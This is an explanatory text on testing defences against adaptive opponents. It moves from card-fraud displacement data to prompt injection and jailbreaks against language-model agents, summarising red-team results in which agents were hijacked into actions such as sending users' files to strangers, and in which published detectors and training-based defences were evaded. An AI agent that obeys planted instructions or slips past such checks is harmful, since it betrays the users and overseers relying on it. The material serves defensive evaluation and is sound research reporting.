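A thief who can't imitate a card's purchase history can look for a channel with weaker checks. These invented figures show a thief's average profit per stolen card before and after a bank adds chips to its cards.

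| How the thief uses the card | Chance of approval | Value of the purchase | Thief's cost | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied card in a shop, before chips | 70% | £200 | £20 | £120 |
| Copied card in a shop, after chips | 10% | £200 | £20 | £0 |
| Card details online | 50% | £160 | £5 | £75 |

Before the change, thieves use copied cards in shops, and the bank loses an average of £140 per card. Afterwards they move online, and the bank loses £80 per card. In-person losses fall by £140 per card, but more than half of that reappears online. The chips still help, because thieves who move have to accept a less profitable method; if it had been more profitable, they would already have been using it.

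The inputs to the online detector have now changed, although the detector itself has not. When there are several channels, the inputs to each depend on the defences in all of them. A team that tests its online detector on last year's online fraud may get a misleading result because colleagues have since improved security in shops. The change would look like ordinary drift to an online merchant who had no part in the decision to improve shop security.

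### Did chip cards push fraud online?

A copied magnetic stripe works as well as the original, but a chip produces a new code for each payment, so data copied from it is almost useless. People often say that chips pushed fraud from shops to the internet.

Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) reports that remote fraud, mostly online, surged in many countries right after they adopted chip cards in the 2000s. The United States began switching only in 2015, so Hayashi checked whether the same thing happened there with debit cards.

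Hayashi measures fraud in basis points, as a share of the value of all payments of the same kind. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, so 10 basis points means $1 lost for every $1,000 spent. Total losses would be a poor guide because spending has grown so much. Remote debit card spending on the largest networks rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so losses would have grown fivefold even at a constant fraud rate.

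US debit payments use two types of network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to authorise a payment and another to clear it, and traditionally relied on a signature. Single-message networks, which grew out of cash machine networks, do both in one message and traditionally use a PIN.

| Fraud rate in basis points | Dual-message | Single-message |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, 2013 | 14.3 | 2.1 |
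| Remote, 2015 | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| Change in remote rate, 2015 to 2017 | up by less than 2 | up by less than 3 |
| Change in remote rate, 2017 to 2019 | up by just over 2 | down |
| In person, 2017 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| In person, 2021 | 14.9 | 3.7 |

Remote fraud on both types of network rose faster in the two years before the switch than in the two years after. Hayashi suggests two reasons why there was no surge. First, thieves had little need to switch to remote fraud because they could still use cards fraudulently in shops. They could copy a card and deliberately damage the copy's chip so that the terminal read the magnetic stripe instead, and they could often use a lost or stolen card without a PIN. Second, US companies already had fairly good online defences by 2015. Countries that switched in the early 2000s had fewer remote payments and so had less reason to develop such defences.

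The in-person rates come from Hayashi's companion study for the Kansas City Fed, and they support the first reason. In-person fraud rose on the dual-message networks even as chips became standard, and fell on the single-message networks, where PINs are more common. Thieves may have moved from the single-message networks to the dual-message ones, but the data don't track individual thieves. Hayashi suggests that more criminals may also have been using hidden devices to copy cards at cash machines and fuel pumps.

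In the worked example's terms, the chance of approval in US shops may never have fallen far enough to make it worthwhile for fraudsters to move. A new defence can displace fraud only if it closes the old channel. The surges elsewhere fit that account, but they were measured by before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in online shopping at the time could have contributed.

The central bank's data end in 2021, but a survey by the debit network Pulse found that the average remote fraud rate rose from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023. The survey weights small and large card issuers equally, and a rise that late is hard to attribute to chip cards.

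### British fraud in 2025

In Britain, some fraud may have moved from stealing card details to deceiving account holders. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) separates unauthorised fraud, in which someone else makes the payment, from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into making it.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
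| Unauthorised losses (£ million) | 783.8 | 730.4 | 726.9 | 708.7 | 744.2 | 703.4 |
| Unauthorised cases (million) | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 2.73 | 3.44 | 3.81 |
| Authorised losses (£ million) | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

In 2025, unauthorised losses fell by 5 per cent while the number of cases rose by 11 per cent. Authorised losses rose by 19 per cent.

Some details suggest that criminals were adapting. Many online card payments now require a one-time passcode, and criminals trick customers into revealing it, then use it to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. UK Finance still credits the passcodes with reducing the average loss from remote card fraud, which fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025.

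The mix of authorised fraud has also changed. In some scams, a criminal diverts a payment that the customer meant for someone else, such as a solicitor. Banks can catch some of these scams by checking the payee's name, and their share of authorised losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the money goes to the person the customer meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster. A name check is little help against a fake investment adviser, and losses from this second kind of scam rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. Investment scams often begin with small payments, so the larger ones that follow look less unusual.

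Other causes could explain the figures too. Victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened, so some of the 2025 losses come from frauds that began much earlier. Britain had 5 per cent more cards in 2025 than in 2023, which gave thieves more to steal. Mobile banking fraud cases rose by 21 per cent in 2025, but more people were using mobile banking. Authorised losses were slightly higher in 2021 than in 2025, so the table doesn't show a steady move from one type of fraud to the other.

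UK Finance, a trade body for banks and other financial firms, has an interest in how people explain these losses. Its members refund many of the victims, and it wants the government to make technology and telecoms companies contribute financially. In its report, UK Finance stresses that 66 per cent of authorised fraud cases begin online, but its own press release puts the online share of losses at 32 per cent. The industry also says it prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, but this figure is harder to check than the losses because a blocked payment never leads to a chargeback.

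## Testing a system against an opponent who adapts, with language models as the current case

A bank that tests a new detector on last year's fraud is using payments that thieves designed to get past the old one. Any collection of past attacks has the same weakness, because the attackers were responding to earlier defences or to none. The test results are a reliable guide only if attackers keep using the same methods. Once the defender deploys the new system, attackers can study it and try something else.

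Testers can account for an opponent who adapts by using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why the order of moves matters. If an attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect samples, train on them and do well against that method. If the method does depend on the model, the attacks change whenever the defender retrains.

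### Three error rates for one system

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads email and can reply to or forward it. Its testers could measure three error rates. The figures here are invented.

| Measure | Inputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case error | 10,000 ordinary emails | 1% |
| Error on recorded attacks | 1,000 attacks that people once used on other systems | 2% |
| Error under adaptive attack | 100 attacks, each revised up to 50 times in response to what the assistant does | 90% |

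All three figures can be correct. Perhaps nearly all the recorded attacks are in one of ten styles, and the company trained the assistant to ignore those. The assistant then does well on the recorded attacks, but an opponent who finds that the ten styles fail will try an eleventh. Collecting more old attacks wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the guarantee that held-out test results will generalize covers only inputs from the same source.

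### Image classifiers that passed their authors' tests

Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers when they studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. In most of this work, the input is a photograph with changes so small that people barely notice them. An attacker with full access to the classifier can compute a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error and repeats this, sometimes thousands of times.

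*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of them made the gradient missing, random or useless. This stopped the standard attack from finding images that the classifier would misjudge, but the images still existed. Using approximate gradients instead, Athalye's group defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The six classified only 0 to 9 per cent of the altered images correctly.

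The most successful of the nine defences was adversarial training, which creates new adversarial examples against the current classifier throughout training. On small photographs, it still classified 47 per cent of altered images correctly. That was a modest success, since an ordinary classifier gets 95 per cent of unaltered images right, but it was consistent with the claims in the defence's original paper.

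Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is missing errors that exist:

- random guessing finds a misclassified image where the gradient attack finds none;
- attackers who can't see inside the classifier do better than attackers who can;
- attackers who may change an image as much as they like still sometimes fail, although they could simply replace it with a picture of something else.

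Testing against adaptive attacks then became normal. Hardly any new defences had such a test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues at least partly defeated all thirteen recent defences they examined. Many researchers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own.

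Tramèr's group needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated, because someone has to study each defence and find the part it depends on.

### Language models that read text from strangers

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. An agent that summarises someone's email has to read whatever strangers send. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, in the hope that it will follow them. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in outside material, such as an email, a web page or a file, and direct when the user types them. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model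 break its developer's rules.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains the underlying weakness. Agents generally receive trusted instructions and outside data in a single input, with no clear separation between them, so an attacker can hide commands in what looks like ordinary data.

CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. The tests used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated offices, banks and other workplaces. In each test, the agent has a legitimate task for a user and comes across text containing instructions to do something else, such as send the user's files to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent follows those instructions.

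The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11 per cent of the time. With help from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI then organised a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team developed new attacks using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace and tested them on tasks it had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, so a real attacker may not need to know much about where an agent is running.

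Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with 25. The average stayed well below 100 per cent because some tasks were much harder to get the agent to do than others. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average also does not measure how much harm each task would cause, and getting an agent to send a harmless email is much less serious than getting it to run a malicious program.

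### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, is the most thorough comparison so far of recorded and adaptive attacks on language models. The researchers tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. In most of the original tests, the reported success rate of attacks was close to zero. On AgentDojo's recorded attacks, for example, it was as low as 1 per cent against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

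Nasr's group chose an attack for each defence and adapted it to that defence. Some attacks used gradients. In others, a language model generated a text, received a score for how well the text worked, and generated another. The group also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences.

| What the defence does | Names | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
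| Adds wording to keep the model to its task or its rules | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, over 90% for the others |
| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 95% for MELON; every attempt for Data Sentinel |

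The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the group didn't test them all on the same tasks. The group also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the outside text. Attacks that ignored this check still succeeded 76 per cent of the time. When attackers knew about it, they succeeded 95 per cent of the time, so keeping it secret lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

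Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many legitimate ones. Spam filters have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Training on known attacks did not protect models from new ones. Collecting more examples may not solve this, because large collections can be repetitive. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training agents on more recorded attacks made them easier to hijack.

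On a selection of the tasks and defences, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time. The group was large, so its result doesn't show how often any one person would have succeeded.

Some defences still work against an attacker who adapts. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a cheaper automated attack against ten defences. Five of them had stopped nearly all recorded attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The adapted attack got past four of those five, but not Progent, which limits the actions an agent may take. Some other defences built into the system around the model also gave protection.

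### Measurements from 2026

Developers of leading models publish their own test results in system cards. Their newer models resist prompt injection much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

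Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better later in the year. According to The Decoder, no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8.

OpenAI reports separate results for direct attacks and for indirect attacks, which are the kind strangers mostly have to use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August results for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained as an attacker, succeeded in about 0.05 per cent of its direct attacks, while 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

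| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |
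| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% |

These rates can't be used to rank the companies, because each company's tests used different attacks and tasks. Even one system card can support different conclusions. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's test. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, argues that the same card shows the model and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking prompt injection, despite a reassuring headline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that by September, Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model on the external test.

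Public competitions test models against attackers the developer did not choose. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports on one in which contestants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents. Only about 3 per cent succeeded, but that was more than 60,000 attacks.

In 2026, CAISI helped analyse a later competition with 13 leading models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and every model failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones weren't always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Attacks that work on weak models are therefore a poor test for a robust one.

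Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than recorded ones against recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers automated jailbreak attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises for a harmful request hardly ever worked any more, and most successes came from attacks that a program revised in response to the model's replies.

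In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a group of AI agents shared notes while searching for successful prompt injections. More capable models were better at working together to find attacks, and the strongest versions of this attack succeeded against even the most robust models. The planted instructions in these tests were harmless. A model fooled by a harmful instruction might still refuse to follow it because it recognised the harm, which would make the model look more resistant to injection than it was.

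### Are research opponents too strong?

A real attacker may have much less time, skill and information than the opponents in these experiments. Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection to the work on images. Most of the defences they surveyed were designed for an attacker who is given a random image and may alter it only slightly. They couldn't find a convincing example of a real product where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice.

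A common example in that literature was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer's group pointed out that someone who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

They considered spam a more realistic problem, because the spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement. Another of their examples is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture or films a television screen to get past a copyright detector. The changes are obvious, but viewers will put up with them to see the fight.

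Evidence from industry supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and some of the others used decades-old tricks.

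Unlike a model in a laboratory, Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block attackers who send large numbers of queries. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't learn right away whether an attempt worked. This takes money and time, yet of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

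*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all the threat models it examined apply somewhere in industry. But researchers often assume that attackers have information they would rarely have in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that detect network intrusions, since outsiders can't see such a program's gradients and aren't meant to query it.

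These are good reasons to doubt that many criminals compute gradients, but an attacker can adapt without doing so. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments needed only the filter's verdicts, and the card fraudster who got a payment through on the third attempt changed only the card and the device. Apruzzese's group themselves describe a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, in which the winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its own expertise.

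The objection is weaker still for language models, because anyone who can write can try an attack. Nasr's group found that gradient attacks on these models were unreliable and that human attackers were more effective. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack AI agents. Once someone has found an attack that works on many models, others can copy it without any skill.

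Some conditions in Nasr's tests favoured the attacker. For instance, the automated attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who plants text on a web page usually won't see that score, or even learn whether an agent has read the page. But they may be able to practise first by running the same detector on their own computer.

The realism objection is most useful as a warning about interpreting the results. A 95 per cent success rate for attackers with a large budget does not mean that 95 per cent of real attacks will succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any defence will fail against an attacker with enough resources, so its purpose is to make attacks require more resources. A defence can do that well even if a determined tester can break it. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because most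 real attackers fit that description.

### What a passed test shows

One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness. If every attack fails, either the system has no weakness of the kind the testers were looking for or they didn't search well enough. Nasr's group wrote that an experiment can, at best, fail to show that a defence is broken.

*RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and tests it with an attacking program that learns from its own successes. Most versions of the defence withstood every attempt, so the program had nothing to learn from and could not improve. The paper therefore does not count this failure as evidence that the defence can withstand adaptive attacks. It claims only that the defence resists attacks chosen without reference to the model.

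A defender who has passed a test can therefore make a claim about a particular threat model and a particular amount of effort. To be useful, the claim should state:

- what the attackers knew about the system, and what they could see of its responses;
- which inputs they could change;
- how many attempts they made, and how much time, skill and computing power they used;
- which version of the system they attacked, in what setting and with which safeguards;
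- what counted as a success.

One can justifiably claim that 200 attempts of a certain kind against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but the broader claim that the model resists prompt injection would be false, given its results with a graphical interface.

The number of tests also limits what the defender can claim. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, because a system with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 129 (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the agent would follow about 23 of every 1,000 such attacks. The 2.3 per cent limit doesn't apply if future attackers use better methods than the testers did.

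Adaptive tests also go out of date. CAISI's red team raised the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11 to 81 per cent by writing attacks adapted to that model. For any later model, these are recorded attacks that a developer can train on, so testers have to look for new ones each time the developer changes the model or its safeguards.
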